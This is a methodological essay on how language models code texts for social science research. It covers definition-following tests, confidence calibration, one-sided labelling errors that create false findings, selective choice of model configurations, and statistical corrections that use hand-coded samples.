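A model can also be consistent because it applies a concept from its training instead of the codebook's. The models that coded news articles for inequality seem to have done this. Halterman and Keith raise this concern in *Codebook LLMs* (2024), using protest as an example.

Ordinary agreement studies can't detect this when the two concepts mostly coincide. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, separated them by attaching each definition to the wrong label. In the care worker study, this would mean swapping the definitions of "complaint" and "short notice". A model that follows the definitions would then label a passage about a late rota "complaint", while a model that relies on the names would label it "short notice". The researchers tested Mistral 7B on 1,000 texts from each of three datasets,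 with ten rearrangements of the definitions.

| Texts | Labels | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Chose another label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protest reports | 8 | 11% | 56% | 32% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 13% | 21% | 65% |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3% | 30% | 58% |

*The remaining answers were invalid.*

Choosing among eight labels at random would match the new definition 12.5% of the time, so the model followed the definitions no better than chance on the protest reports. Training it further on human-coded examples made it more accurate with the normal codebook and more likely to keep the original labels when the definitions moved, but no more likely to follow the definitions. The same was true of Llama 3.1 8B, except for a gain of two percentage points on the manifestos. A team could therefore see its accuracy improve and wrongly conclude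 that the model had learned to apply the codebook.

Mistral 7B is small and old, and newer models may follow such instructions much better. The test is also artificial, since a human coder who found the definition of a march under "rally" might assume that someone had mixed up the entries.

Definitions do have some effect on small models. He and colleagues gave small models a codebook in which the right code can depend on whether an action has happened yet. A hunger strike, for example, is coded "threaten" when an activist announces it, "protest" when he stages it, and "yield" when he ends it after negotiations. Average F1 across the 15 codes rose from 0.457 with the names alone to 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with examples and rules for difficult cases. The word "yield" alone doesn't show that the code covers the end of a hunger strike, so the models must have used some of the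 codebook's explanations.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, studied toxicity, whose definition varies from one project to the next. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), their plain-language account of the research, gives the example of "you are awful at this", which might count as toxic in an online game but not under a definition of hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group. They asked nine models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic and measured how close each explanation was to the definition used in each of six datasets. Models whose explanations were closer tended to code more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. Having memorised the texts didn't seem to improve accuracy.

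Providing the dataset's own definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. When a model had mislabelled a text without a definition, adding definitions, examples or both corrected the label 34.8% of the time. For errors the model had made with over 90% confidence, the rate was 20.8%.

But definitions did affect the models' labels. When Casanova and colleagues substituted a narrow definition of hate speech from another dataset, the share of texts the models labelled as toxic was 7 to 12 percentage points too low. With two broad definitions, it was 9 to 13 points too high. Models seem able to broaden or narrow a familiar concept when told to, but have much more trouble when a definition contradicts the name of the code. That would explain why Dunivin got better results by renaming "Academic Repute" after several new definitions had failed. Most of the models in these tests date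 from 2024 or earlier, so a researcher using a newer one would have to repeat the test. A simple way to do this is to include some passages that fit the everyday meaning of a code but not the codebook's definition.

### Confidence and calibration

Researchers can ask a model to give its confidence with every label, and many would like to use that number to decide which labels a person should check. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Of all the labels with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct, and likewise at every other level:

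P(label is correct | confidence = q) = q

Researchers usually summarize calibration with expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Suppose a model codes 60 passages with 95% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and codes another 40 with 70% confidence and gets 65% right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05. Weighted by each group's share of the passages, the error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

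Across the five models in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, the model's code matched the one people had assigned in 66% of cases where its confidence was at least 0.9, and in 29% of cases where it was below 0.7. The models differed a lot in how informative their confidence was.

| Model | How agreement with people changed with confidence |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Rose steadily from 17% in the lowest band to 83% at 0.9 or above |
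| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 points higher at high confidence than at low, but uneven at the low end |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 points higher at high confidence than at low |
| GPT-4o | Rose from 27% to 64%, with no confidence score above 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Nearly flat between 0.5 and 0.9, and higher only above that |

Having a person review every code with a confidence below 0.9 would work fairly well for Claude Opus, but for GPT-4o it would mean reviewing every code. A cut-off of 0.7 would be nearly useless for Gemini, because fewer than 9% of its codes fell below it and those were hardly worse than the codes just above. These figures measure agreement with people rather than correctness. The blind expert agreed with the models in about half the cases where they differed from people, so some of the confident codes that people hadn't assigned may have been right.

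In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) found poor calibration across eight models and 14 concepts, such as politeness and formality. The models scored each text from 0 to 100 and estimated the probability that their score was close enough to the human one. The calibration error of these estimates ranged from 0.342 for GPT-5-nano to 0.540 for Ministral 8B. GPT-5-mini's scores had the highest correlation with human scores, but its calibration error was 0.466, so a model can score texts relatively well and still estimate poorly how likely its scores are to be right. All the models except DeepSeek-V3.2 are small or cheap, and larger ones may do better.

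Wang and colleagues also measured a model's confidence by running it several times and counting how many of its scores fell close together. For seven of the eight models, this was even less well calibrated than asking the model to state its confidence as a number. GPT-5-mini's calibration error rose from 0.466 to 0.654 on the texts used for this comparison, because its repeated scores were usually close to each other but often far from the human score.

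Statistical adjustment can bring the calibration error below 0.03, but it sometimes makes the confidence scores useless. If a model is right 70% of the time, giving every label a confidence of 70% produces perfect calibration but doesn't show which labels to check. Wang and colleagues found that several standard methods pushed the scores towards this result.

A model's confidence also doesn't show whether the definition it was given captures the intended concept. When Casanova and colleagues gave models a definition from the wrong dataset, average confidence stayed between 85.0% and 90.6%, compared with 88.1% for the right one. The narrowest definition produced the highest confidence. Confidence may instead reflect how clearly a text fits the instructions.

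Discarding labels with low confidence can therefore make results worse. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano score about 4,000 sentences from the minutes of the US central bank's interest-rate committee for whether they favoured tighter or looser policy. They estimated how strongly the scores were related to inflation. The coefficient was 0.0855 with human labels, 0.0477 with all the model's labels, and 0.0261, less than a third of the human estimate, with only the model's labels above 90% confidence. The human estimate used every sentence, so some of the drop from 0.0477 to 0.0261 may come from losing sentences rather than from mislabelling the ones that remained.

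## How labelling errors turn into false findings

Suppose a researcher has 20,000 forum posts by care workers whom a care home employs directly (group A) and another 20,000 by workers who come through an agency (group B). In each group, 30% of the posts describe a real complaint to the employer. A model coder catches 90% of these in both groups. It also flags some posts that contain no complaint, such as ones in which a relative urges the worker to make one. Agency workers write more posts of that kind, so the model wrongly flags 15% of the other posts in group B but only 5% in group A. The share of posts it codes as complaints is

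reported share = true share × share of complaints caught + (1 − true share) × share of other posts wrongly flagged

Group A: 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.305

Group B: 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.375

The labels show a complaint rate 7 percentage points higher among agency workers, although the true difference is zero. The standard error is about 0.47 points, so the gap is about 15 standard errors and would pass any conventional significance test. A researcher would have little reason to suspect the error from the model's accuracy, which is 93.5% in group A and 86.5% in group B.

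A larger sample makes the false finding look more certain. With 200 posts per group, the expected gap would still be 7 points, but the standard error would be 4.7 points, so the researcher would probably report no significant difference. Cheap labels let researchers afford very large samples, which shrink the standard error but not the false gap.

The false gap comes from a one-sided error, which falls more often in one direction, or on one group of texts, than on another. If the model had wrongly flagged 5% of the other posts in both groups, it would have reported 30.5% for each. Error rates that are the same in both groups can't create a gap, though they can shrink a real one. With true shares of 30% and 40%, the same model would report a gap of 8.5 points instead of 10. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) draws the same distinction,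 describing random error as weakening observed associations and systematic error as distorting them in a particular direction.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, warns that a model with 95% accuracy can still bias an analysis if its errors are related to the variables under study. With two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no code, a 5% error rate can create a false gap of up to 10 percentage points if every error pushes the groups apart.

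Even when a model's overall average is correct, comparisons between groups can still be wrong. Suppose a model scores how angry each post is from 0 to 10, and its scores are half a point too high for agency workers and half a point too low for other workers. If each group has the same number of posts, the overall average is right, but the difference between the groups is wrong by a full point. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the general algebra, though for research that replaces survey respondents with models.

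Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 hospital records to compare random and one-sided errors. Three artificial annotators coded whether each record mentioned a bad reaction to a drug. The new drug's true effect, as a logistic regression coefficient, was 1.0.

| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
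| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% of reactions to the old one | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% of reactions to the old one | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator came closest to the truth, though only slightly closer than the third. The third would have led a researcher to exaggerate the drug's risk, while the second would have made the drug look much safer than it was. Yang and Wang chose these error rates themselves, so the simulation shows what one-sided errors can do but doesn't measure how often real models make them.

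### Errors that depend on who is speaking

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) looked for one-sided errors in LLM coding of open-ended interviews. Interviewers in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, had asked 2,407 Rohingya refugees and local residents about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists coded 789 of the interviews, one question and answer at a time, using a codebook they had developed from the transcripts. The codebook makes some subtle distinctions, such as between an "ambition" (wanting a child to become a doctor) and an "aspiration" (wanting the child to live with dignity).

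The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 a definition of each code and four worked examples with reasoning. They tested 19 codes, one at a time. For comparison, they trained a small conventional classifier for each code on the sociologists' labels. On interviews set aside for testing, the small classifiers had an average F1 of 0.54, GPT-3.5 had 0.41, and both versions of Llama 2 were below 0.30. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 90.9%, but most codes were rare, so a model that never applied them would also have scored well.

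All three language models applied most of the codes too often, and to different degrees. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about three times as common in GPT-3.5's.

The researchers then tested whether the errors were related to the respondents' traits, including refugee status, schooling, income and the sex of the eldest child. The language models' errors were related to these traits for many codes, but the small classifiers' errors were for only one of the 19, "no ambition".

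The regression tables also indicate which parents the models miscoded. An error appears to be the human label minus the model's, since this fits the models' tendency to overuse codes. If so, all three language models wrongly assigned "no ambition" more often to parents with less schooling. GPT-3.5 did so about 0.6 percentage points less often for each extra year of school. It also overused "secular aspirations", even for parents with no schooling, and this overuse grew by about 0.4 percentage points with each extra year. A researcher who relied on its labels would tend to overstate how much schooling raises parents' hopes for their children.

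Some conclusions changed depending on which labels were used. With the sociologists' labels, refugees were significantly more likely than residents to have low educational ambitions for their child, and the child's sex made no significant difference. With GPT-3.5's labels, the refugee coefficient changed sign and was no longer significant, while parents of sons seemed significantly more likely to have low ambitions. With labels from the small classifiers, which the researchers used to extend the sociologists' coding to more interviews, parents of sons seemed less likely to have low ambitions, though this result was only marginally significant.

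The comparison favours the small classifiers in one respect, because they learned from the same sociologists whose labels served as the gold standard. If the sociologists habitually read refugees' answers differently from residents', the classifiers would have copied the habit, and the test would not have counted this as an error. Translation may also have affected the results. The language models read machine translations into English, and interviews in Rohingya had already been translated into Bengali, so refugees' words may have lost more of their meaning.

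In the 2025 journal version, Ashwin and colleagues add Llama 3 and reach the same conclusion. They suspect the problem will persist as models improve, but even Llama 3 is now an old model. The study's test, which regresses the errors on respondents' traits, is a more lasting contribution than its findings about particular models because it needs only a hand-coded sample and a few lines of code.

### Models that avoid a label or overuse it

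Models can also make one-sided errors on labels that are awkward to give. Survey respondents tend to give answers that others will approve of, which researchers call social-desirability bias. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, looked for a similar bias in three small open models, Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. The models labelled tweets for six tasks, including hate speech, offensive language and views on abortion, with four prompts each.

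| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets called hateful | Reported share of hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% |

*Results with the neutral prompt. The human labels put the share of hate speech at 43.0%.*

Mistral and Qwen labelled too many tweets offensive, while Zephyr labelled too few, missing 72.9% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagging only 3.1% of the others.

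Zephyr's total for hate speech was exactly right, but only because its missed and false labels cancelled out. They would not cancel in a comparison between groups. Suppose 20% of tweets on one forum and 60% on another are hateful, and Zephyr's error rates on both match those in the table. It would label about 33% and 51% of the tweets hateful, shrinking a gap of 40 points to 18. Checking a model's total against a hand-coded sample would not reveal this. The researcher would have to count missed and false labels separately, as Kotte recommends.

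On abortion, all three models made opinion look more moderate than the human labels did. The human labels classed 67.5% of the tweets as opposed to abortion, while Zephyr classed 27.9% that way and Mistral and Qwen 43.9% each. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Mistral's figure to 53.9% but lowered Qwen's to 40.7%. A prompt that stressed safety and fairness lowered Mistral's to 37.1%. None of the prompts fixed the problem for any model.

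These results are stronger evidence that the models' errors lean in particular directions than that social desirability causes them. Kotte counts both avoiding a harmful label and overusing it as signs of the bias, so almost any lopsided result on these tasks would fit the theory. The three models also differ in architecture, data and training, so, as Kotte acknowledges, it is impossible to isolate a cause. The abortion result comes from only 280 tweets, and all three models are small, with about 7 billion parameters each.

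### LLM hacking

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion. It uses "LLM hacking" for any case in which a researcher reaches a wrong conclusion, by accident or on purpose, because of how the LLM was configured. The name comes from p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

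The study collected 37 coding tasks from 21 datasets, with texts ranging from party manifestos and tweets to survey answers. Eighteen models labelled these texts, using five to seven prompts for each task, and produced 13 million labels. The models were GPT-4o, its smaller version, and members of the Llama 3, Qwen and Gemma families, so none is recent.

The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. One was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour manifestos. They tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and again with the labels from every configuration. In all, this took 1.4 million regressions. They treated the result with human labels as correct and distinguished four ways in which a model's labels could lead to a different one. In the care worker study,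 these would be:

| Error | Result with human labels | Result with the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Type I (false positive) | No significant difference | Agency workers complain significantly more |
| Type II (false negative) | Agency workers complain significantly more | No significant difference |
| Type S (wrong sign) | Agency workers complain significantly more | Agency workers complain significantly less |
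| Type M (wrong magnitude) | Agency workers complain more, by 10 points | Agency workers complain more, by 4 points |

The overall risk of a wrong conclusion combines the first three:

risk = (Type I rate + Type II rate + Type S rate) / 2

The formula divides the sum by two because Type I errors can occur only where the human labels show no difference, and the other two types of error only where they show one. This gives the two kinds of hypothesis equal weight, so a risk of 31% is an average of two error rates. The share of all 2,361 hypotheses that a model gets wrong may be somewhat different.

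| Labels from | Overall risk | Type I | Type II | Type S | Average error in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 77.1% |
| Random labels | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | not reported |

Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. Labels from the smallest models did so about half the time, which is hardly better than random labels. Increasing Llama's size from 1 to 8 billion parameters reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion by almost 14 percentage points, but going from 8 to 70 billion reduced it by only another 5. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant result in the right direction, the effect size was within 10% of the estimate from human labels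 in only 2.7% of cases.

The results also give some evidence that the models' errors are one-sided. Baumann and colleagues added random mistakes to the correct labels until the labels' F1 matched a model's. For several models and tasks, the model's own labels led to more wrong conclusions than the labels with random mistakes.

A researcher who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, a difference could be invented in 69.7% of cases and hidden in 68.1%.

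The number of attempts explains part of this. Eighteen models with five prompts each make 90 configurations. In 90 independent tests at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. The configurations are not independent, because they all label the same texts, but the 94.4% still measures how often someone could get a false positive by trying dozens of them and reporting one. It is a poor guide to the risk for a researcher who picks one configuration and sticks with it.

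### What predicts a wrong conclusion

Baumann and colleagues used a regression to find which factors are associated with wrong conclusions. The regression explains only 15.4% of the total variance. They report each factor's share of that 15.4%, so each factor's share of the total is much smaller.

| Factor | Share of explained variance | Share of all variance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the original analysis found a significant difference | 56.6% | 8.7% |
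| Task | 20.8% | 3.2% |
| Distance from the significance threshold | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| F1 score | 7.7% | 1.2% |
| Model | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Examples and detail in the prompt | 0.1% | 0.02% |

*Interactions between factors make up the remainder of the explained variance.*

None of these factors helps much in predicting whether a given conclusion will be wrong. Average risk did differ a lot between tasks, from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some tasks on ideology and framing, depending on the model.

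The tiny figure for prompts covers only whether the prompt included examples and how detailed it was. It was calculated after allowing for the F1 score, so it excludes any effect a prompt has by improving the labels. It is also an average, and McLaren and colleagues, like Messing, found that rewording can help one model while harming another. Someone hunting for a significant result can still exploit those differences.

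A high F1 score did not guarantee a correct conclusion. In a task that coded whether essays mentioned being a housewife, some configurations reached an F1 of 0.93 but had a risk of 50%. A rare code could produce this combination. If 5% of the essays had the code and a model never applied it, its weighted F1, which counts each category in proportion to its size, would be about 0.93. Comparisons based on its labels would never show a false difference but would miss every real one, for a risk of (0 + 1 + 0) / 2, or 50%. This may not be what happened here, but the possibility is a good reason to check performance on the rare category separately.

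Baumann and colleagues also found no relationship between agreement among human annotators and the risk of a wrong conclusion. That finding is weak, because they had removed the texts on which annotators disagreed. As a result, Krippendorff's alpha was 1, meaning perfect agreement, in most tasks that had an agreement figure, which left little variation in agreement to compare with the risk.

### Card's objections

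Dallas Card, who works on computational social science, discusses the study in *Language Model Hacking*. Card is convinced that results can vary widely with the configuration, even when models are fairly accurate, but has several objections to how the study counts errors.

The most obvious objection to the study is that it treats human labels as the truth. Some of these came from crowdworkers or student assistants, and a good model may be more reliable. When a model's labels fail to reproduce a published effect, the model may have missed something real, or the original finding may have come from p-hacking. Removing disputed texts partly answers this objection, because the remaining labels are probably better than usual. But in more than a third of the tasks each text had only one label, so disputed texts could not be identified. The study also doesn't compare the models with a second team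 of human coders, who would sometimes have reached different conclusions from the first.

Card also considers many of the hypotheses artificial. Just over half came from splitting the texts by features such as their length or whether they contained a certain word, rather than by information like the author's party or sex. Few researchers would have a reason to test some of these. A keyword may also influence the model's label directly. If the word "Trump" biases a model towards labelling a tweet as having a political frame, comparing tweets with and without the name will make that bias look like a real difference between them. Such one-sided error is realistic, but a study made up largely of these comparisons may overstate how common it is. The headline figures pool all the hypotheses, so a reader can't tell how much they depend on the artificial ones.

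Relying on significance thresholds causes further problems. If human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and a model's labels give 0.06, the study counts this as a wrong conclusion, even though the two estimates may be almost identical. Baumann and colleagues found that the risk of a false positive approached 70% when the human p-value was just above 0.05. Card attributes this to the fragility of the threshold rather than to language models. The null hypotheses may also be false, because almost everything in social data is related to everything else at least slightly. A "false positive" may therefore be a small real difference that the human labels could not establish.

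Card suggests making more use of the study's hypotheses that compare randomly split groups of texts, where the true difference is known to be zero. These would cleanly measure how easily someone could find a false positive by trying many configurations. However, they can't detect the kind of error in the two-group example, because a model's mistakes fall equally on both random groups except by chance. Any single configuration should therefore produce false positives about 5% of the time, however bad its labels are. The 26% that Baumann and colleagues report for the best models must come from the other splits, where one-sided errors are hard to tell apart from small real differences without better human labels.

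Card's last objection is to the name "LLM hacking". Baumann and colleagues distinguish it from p-hacking because it changes the data rather than the analysis. Card regards labelling by a model as part of the analysis, which would make LLM hacking a special case of p-hacking with many more options to choose from. This seems right when a researcher tries many prompts and reports the one that worked. It fits less well with accidental LLM hacking, as in the two-group example, where the researcher tried only one configuration and the false finding came entirely from measurement error. The term covers both selective reporting and measurement error, which call for different remedies.

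### Re-running published studies with other models

Comparing models with each other avoids the dispute over human labels, and Card notes that this alone can show how much room there is for manipulation. Yang and Wang made this comparison by re-running two published studies with eight models, keeping the data and the analysis the same. All eight were open-weight models, such as Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and gpt-oss, so the results don't cover the strongest commercial models of 2026.

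The first study was a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American pupils in their first two years of school. The programme raised trained raters' scores for the pupils' social studies essays by an effect size of 0.44. With the models' scores, the effect size ranged from 0.19 (Olmo 3 7B) to 0.35 (Gemma 3 27B), so the largest estimate was 84% higher than the smallest. For science essays, the largest estimate was twice the smallest.

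The programme showed a significant benefit on the social studies essays whichever of the eight models scored them, but every model's scores gave a smaller estimate of the effect than the human scores did. A reader who only wanted to know whether the programme worked would have got the same answer each time, but a school deciding whether it was worth the money might not. Random scoring errors can shrink an effect size, but they should shrink it least for the model whose scores follow the human ones most closely. The scores from gpt-oss-120b had the highest correlation with the human scores, at 0.73, yet they gave a lower estimate than Gemma's, which had a correlation of 0.65. Some models therefore probably treated the two groups' essays differently, for example by giving less credit for what the programme had taught.

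In the second study, Rozenas and Stukal had argued that Russian state television credited Russian officials with good economic news and blamed outside forces for bad news. Crowdworkers had coded whether each item attributed the news to officials, and good news was about 24 percentage points more likely than bad news to be coded that way. Labels from two of the eight models reversed the result, so that bad news seemed more likely to be attributed to officials. One of the two was Gemma, the model that had come closest to the human estimate in the literacy trial.

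Gemma and gpt-oss-120b, which confirmed the original finding, gave different labels to half of the news items. Across all pairs of annotators, including the crowdworkers, disagreement ranged from 29% to 66%. These figures suggest that the models understood the task differently. Attribution is often only implied in a news item, and "attributed to officials" could mean that officials caused the event or only that the report mentions them. The re-analysis can't show which reading is best, and the crowdworkers may not have agreed on one either. But if a finding depends on which reading a model uses, the codebook needs to specify one before anyone codes the full dataset.

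### Scoring jobs for their exposure to AI

More capable models do not necessarily agree more closely. Economists who study AI's effect on employment often start by asking a language model to rate how exposed each occupation is to AI. The model applies a written rubric to short descriptions of the tasks in a job, a form of deductive coding. Other researchers then treat the scores as data on the jobs.

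In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 score the same tasks with the most widely used exposure rubric. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, and pairs of models agreed on as few as 57% of the task labels. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, one model rated 3% of occupations as high-risk and another rated 51%. Claude ranked accountants among the most exposed workers, while Gemini ranked them much lower.

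The choice of model also changed the findings on employment. When the researchers compared how outcomes changed over time for more and less exposed workers, the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold between models. In a similar analysis of counties, one model's scores gave a significant negative effect and another's a positive effect that was not significant. In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin summarises this as one model predicting job losses and another job gains, which makes the second result sound firmer than it was. Still, readers would have concluded from the first model's scores that AI was reducing employment, but found no evidence of that in the second's.

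It isn't clear what the right scores would be. Yin argues that the disagreement may reflect an unclear concept, because "exposure" could mean that AI can do part of a task, that it makes workers more productive, or that jobs will disappear. There is also a problem that most coding projects don't have, which is that a newer model may rate jobs differently because AI has become more capable, because the model reads the rubric differently, or both. Researchers therefore can't update the scores simply by running the old rubric again.

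*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) suggests that such instability is not inevitable. It compared Gemini 3.8 Flash with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 on a different rubric, about whether AI could learn a task through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Across occupations, Gemini's scores correlated at about 0.97 with those of each of the other two models, and the three models' average scores were close, at 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1. Either the newer models or the different rubric could explain the improvement, but agreement between models doesn't show that the scores are right.

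Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by using ranks instead of scores. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) ranks jobs because the share of British jobs with an exposure score above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. Ranking works if one model scores every job higher than another model does by the same amount, since the order stays the same. It would not have helped with the scores that Yin and colleagues compared, because Northwestern University reports that those models' rankings barely correlated. It also would not remove an error that consistently moved some kinds of job up the list and others down.

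## Correcting model labels and fixing choices in advance

If people code a random sample of the texts, a researcher can measure a model's one-sided errors and subtract them from the estimate. In the care workers example, the model labelled 30.5% of posts by directly employed workers (group A) and 37.5% of posts by agency workers (group B) as complaints, although the true share was 30% in both groups. Suppose people code 400 randomly chosen posts from each group's 20,000.

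### Subtracting the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general way to combine a small trusted sample with a large set of machine predictions. They applied it to fields such as astronomy and genomics, but it works for codes too, and it makes no assumptions about the model that supplies the predictions. For a share, with labels of 1 or 0, the estimate is

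corrected share = average model label over all texts + average of (human label − model label) in the hand-coded sample

In a typical sample of 400 posts from group B, the model misses 12 of the 120 complaints and wrongly flags 42 of the 280 other posts. The human label minus the model label is 1 for each missed complaint, −1 for each wrongly flagged post and 0 for every other post. The average difference is (12 − 42) / 400, or −7.5 percentage points, and adding it to the model's estimate of 37.5% gives 30%. In group A, the model misses 12 complaints and wrongly flags 14 posts, so the correction is only −0.5 points.

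A real sample would differ from these typical numbers by chance, and the standard error takes that into account:

(standard error)² = variance of (human − model) / hand-coded texts + variance of model labels / all texts

For group B, the variance of the corrected estimate is 0.129 / 400 + 0.234 / 20,000, which gives a standard error of about 1.8 points. The 400 hand-coded posts alone would give a standard error of 2.3 points. People would have to code about 630 posts to match the corrected estimate's precision without a model.

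| Estimate from | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 30.5% (0.3) | 37.5% (0.3) | 7.0 points (0.5) |
| 400 hand-coded posts per group alone | 30.0% (2.3) | 30.0% (2.3) | 0.0 points (3.2) |
| Both, with the correction | 30.0% (1.3) | 30.0% (1.8) | 0.0 points (2.3) |

*Expected results, with standard errors in percentage points in brackets.*

The false gap disappears, and the standard error of the gap rises from 0.5 to 2.3 points. The smaller figure was misleading because it left out the model's errors.

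A later version of the method multiplies the model's labels by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. Setting λ to 0 uses only the hand-coded sample, and setting it to 1 gives the formula above. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ and that, with a suitable λ, it is guaranteed to be at least as precise as hand coding alone. For group B the best value is about two thirds, which lowers the standard error from 1.8 to 1.6 points. Researchers have to estimate λ from the data, however, so the guarantee can fail in small samples. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only a marginal improvement in a case where the model's judgements were weakly correlated with people's.

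### Correcting each label

Researchers often want a regression instead of a single share, for example to compare agency workers with others of the same age. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, therefore correct the labels themselves, a method they call design-based supervised learning. In its simplest form,

corrected label = model label + (R / p) × (human label − model label)

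Here R is 1 if people coded the text and 0 if they didn't, and p is the text's known chance of selection. In the example p is 400 / 20,000, or 0.02, so dividing by p multiplies each error by 50. Posts keep the model's label if nobody coded them or if the human coder agreed with the model. A sampled post that the model wrongly labelled a complaint gets a corrected label of 1 − 50 = −49, and a sampled complaint that the model missed gets 0 + 50 = 50.

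These numbers can't be used to decide whether a particular post contains a complaint, but their sum is a sound estimate of how many posts do. The model flagged 7,500 of group B's 20,000 posts. The 42 posts it wrongly flagged in the sample lower the total by 2,100, and the 12 complaints it missed raise it by 600, which leaves 6,000, or 30% of the group's posts.

This works however bad the model is. Over many random samples, people code a given text with probability p and don't code it with probability 1 − p, so its average corrected label is

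p × [model + (human − model) / p] + (1 − p) × model = human

The model's label cancels out. A better model makes the estimate more precise but doesn't affect whether it is unbiased.

In the full method, Egami and colleagues replace the model's raw label with a prediction learned from the hand-coded texts. In group B, only 72% of the posts that the model flags are complaints, so a flagged post would count as about 0.72 instead of 1. They learn each text's prediction from other parts of the sample, so that the text's own human label doesn't influence it. This is called cross-fitting.

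The chance of selection can vary from text to text. A team might code by hand 10% of the posts on which several models disagree and 1% of the others, and then multiply the errors by 10 and 100 respectively. But every text needs some chance of selection, because a team that checked only the disagreements would miss the errors that all the models share.

A convenience sample makes the correction unreliable because the model's errors on it may differ from those on the rest of the texts. Suppose people code 400 easy-to-judge posts from each group, and the model wrongly flags only 5% of the non-complaints among them. The correction would then be about −0.5 points in both groups. Group B's corrected estimate would be 37%, and the false gap of 7 points would remain. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, give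 the same warning about coding the most recent, most ambiguous or easiest documents.

A random sample can also become unrepresentative later. If the researcher revises the prompt until the model labels the hand-coded texts correctly, the model will make fewer errors on them than on other texts. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* therefore advises keeping the sample strictly separate from any examples in the prompt. It also suggests balancing the sample across categories. This suits a test of accuracy, but if the same sample is to correct an estimate, the researcher needs to record each text's chance of selection. A sample of last year's posts also cannot correct the labels of next year's, because the new posts had no chance of selection.

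### Do corrected estimates beat hand coding alone?

In most tests, the correction removes bias. Egami and colleagues had an older model, Flan-UL2, label 17 datasets and corrected its labels with 100 hand-coded texts. The model was 78% accurate at recognising misinformation, but the share estimated from its labels was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true share in only 0.6% of trials. The correction removed the bias, and the interval then contained the true share in 96% of trials.

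Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ran a harder test with newer models in three replications. In one, they used about 2,900 tweets by members of the US Congress to ask which party was less civil. According to the hand labels, Republicans were slightly more civil. All ten combinations of model and prompt gave the opposite result, and eight of these results were statistically significant. After correction, every estimate was within about 0.02 of the one from the full set of hand labels, including one from a model that had mislabelled 48% of the tweets. The correction also worked in the other two replications, on political threats in news articles and attack advertising by candidates. In both, the best model's labels had given nearly the right answer without correction, but a researcher with only a small hand-coded sample could not have known that.

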